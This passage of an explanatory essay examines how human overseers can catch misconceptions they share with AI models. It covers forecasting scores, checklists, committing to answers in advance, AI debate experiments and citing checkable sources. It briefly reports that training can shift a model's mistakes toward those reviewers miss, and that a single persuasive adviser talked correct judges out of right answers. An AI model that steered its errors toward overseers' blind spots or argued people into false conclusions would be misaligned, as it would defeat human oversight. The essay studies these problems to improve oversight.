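Fixed code can't solve that problem, because it calculates whatever comparison it is given. If someone ran it on the 28 online accounts of the useless pill described earlier, it would calculate delta P correctly and the pill would still look effective.

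With forecasts, overseers can routinely check their own judgments and the model's against outcomes without running a new trial. The model and the overseer each write down probabilities, and someone scores them once the outcomes are known. A common measure is the *Brier score*, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

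The forecasts have to cover people who did not take the remedy. Suppose 40% of people with a cold recover within four days, with or without a pill. A believer who has mostly watched people take the pill might forecast 40% for them, which is exactly right, and 20% for people who take nothing. The mistake appears only in the second group:

- believer's score: 0.4 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.28
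- score for a forecast of 40%: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24.

It would take roughly 100 untreated people to distinguish that gap clearly from chance. Outcomes also take a long time to observe, and some can't be observed at all. Nobody can rerun the gas accident with a working alarm to see whether the worker would have lived.

### Outside specialists, prompts and checklists

A specialist from another field may not share the habits that let a mistake persist. A statistician who has never taken a safety course might ask where the 88% figure came from. But outsiders help less with beliefs that are common everywhere, since a statistician may believe in cold remedies too. Outsiders also know less about the subject, so they may reject a claim that is odd but true.

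Second opinions in general seem to make people reject some correct advice as well as incorrect advice. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people made decisions with advice from an AI system. When a second opinion always accompanied the advice, people followed the system less often both when it was wrong and when it was right. The effect was similar whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI system. Letting people choose when to ask a peer avoided this drawback in some cases, but someone who is confident in a misconception has little reason to ask.

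An instruction to question the premise, like the one that worked well on teachers' questions about brain myths, gives the model no new information. It can help when the overseer is mistaken about something the model already knows, but it is much less useful when the model shares the mistake.

A written diagnostic procedure can catch more mistakes if it makes people collect facts they would otherwise ignore. G-SHARE's questions left out staffing. For the gas accident, a checklist that required maintenance records and staffing levels would lead investigators to consider the broken alarm and the job cuts, even if they believed that workers cause most accidents. Someone who doesn't share that belief should help write the checklist.

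### Committing to a view in advance

Overseers can also write down their own answer before they read the model's. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier research in which people followed wrong AI advice less often if they had already made their own decision. In the paper's experiment, this protection seemed to weaken when the AI explained why the person's choice was worse than the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) cites evidence that people follow AI advice even when it conflicts with both their own assessment and an expert's.

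Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each of two answers, read GPT-4's answer, researched the question online and then gave a new estimate. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Everyone gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't show whether doing so helped, but it didn't prevent them from becoming more confident in wrong answers.

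Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had beaten both the model and people working alone. They suggest that participants often answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can't catch a shared misconception, because overseers will give the folk answer whether they rely on their own belief or defer to the model.

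Committing to an answer before seeing the model's protects overseers from errors the model might talk them into, but not from errors they already hold. A developer can still compare overseers' first answers with the model's to find the mistakes they shared from the start. Overseers could also commit to what would change their minds. For instance, before reading a trial, they might decide to stop recommending the pills if fewer than 5 extra people in 100 recover.

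### Debate in front of a mistaken judge

In an AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. If one of the answers is correct, the judge will hear a case for it, even if the judge and both models would normally give the other answer.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought the virus was man-made and doubted vaccines or masks. These participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In others, a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an answer chosen at random.

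| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups, but for sceptics its advantage over the single adviser could easily be chance. The comparison also favours debate, because the researchers chose the debate judges from people who had already done well in the adviser sessions. (They tested climate claims too, but only with AI judges.)

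Sceptics were right about most claims from the start, so their overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well debate corrects mistakes. The results for judges whose first answer was wrong are more useful. Debate corrected 62% of these answers when the judge had low confidence, but only 33% when confidence was high. The single adviser corrected 42% of the high-confidence errors, though that difference could also be due to chance. Many folk misconceptions are probably more like the high-confidence errors.

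Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured mistaken beliefs more directly in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific developments that many people doubt or haven't heard of. For example, participants might first say whether supersonic aircraft exist, then choose between two statements about American policy on them, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again.

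Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. For the 45 who began with the false general belief, it rose from 20% to 44%. That increase was not statistically significant, and 44% is still below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of these people may have become unsure and guessed. However, people who began with the true belief did not get worse, so confusion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. A single adviser did not improve accuracy, but it raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

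The participants knew little about these subjects and had no personal experience that seemed to confirm their beliefs, unlike someone who took a pill and got better. Folk misconceptions could therefore be harder to correct.

Adding judges helped less when most of them began with the same mistake. Carro and colleagues grouped human judges in threes and took the majority vote. In groups where most members began with the false belief, accuracy rose from 19% to 42%, about the same as for individuals.

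AI judges were less reliable. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. In panels of seven copies of Claude that discussed the debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of the same size with mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Mixing models and personas seems to help, although telling a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for a misconception learned in training.

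#### Allowing for errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, offers a theoretical proposal meant to make debate safe even when nobody knows where the judge is wrong. Alice argues for a claim and Bob argues against it. Whenever the argument depends on a human judgement, Bob may replace that judgement with his own, but only on a small share of questions, such as 5%. Alice can then win only if her argument would survive errors on any 5% of questions.

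The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. People might be wrong about 5% of the questions they normally meet but half of those that come up in a debate about cold remedies, and trained debaters might steer toward such questions. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which training shifts a model's mistakes toward those that reviewers are least likely to catch. The rule could also block true claims, because if a claim depends on only a few judgements, Bob can overrule all of them and stay well within the limit.

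### When the model contradicts popular belief

An overseer who distrusts popular beliefs could make the opposite mistake and trust a model because it disagrees with them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 causal questions, and the popular belief is right on 900 of them. The model contradicts 80 of the 100 false beliefs, but also 45 of the 900 true ones, so 80 of its 125 unpopular answers (64%) are right. An overseer who accepted all 125 would introduce 45 new errors, while rejecting them all would lose the 80 corrections.

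A persuasive explanation doesn't help the overseer tell these answers apart. Rahman and colleagues had a single adviser argue for right and wrong answers equally often, which let them measure how much people followed its advice in each case.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
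| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |

The adviser corrected about three-quarters of the mistaken judges when it argued for the truth, but it also talked half of the correct judges out of the right answer. The first row, where the adviser defended the judge's mistake, is the closest to a shared error, and only about a fifth of those judges abandoned the mistake.

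Whether people accept a correction also depends on what they think of its source. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, 34.4% of people who read no warning fully gave up their economic misconception, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest warning about political bias. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions in both groups.

Evidence the overseer can check is more useful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations made people rely on a model more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. For the cold remedy, a model could give the number of people who recovered with and without the pills, explain how the researchers assigned participants to groups, and link to the trial. The overseer could then confirm the numbers without first trusting the model or changing their mind about homeopathy.

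Checking a model's cited source can catch a shared mistake only if the source contains evidence about outcomes, because many sources just repeat the belief. If a model cited a safety textbook for the claim that unsafe acts cause 88% of accidents, an overseer could find the figure in the book and approve the mistake.
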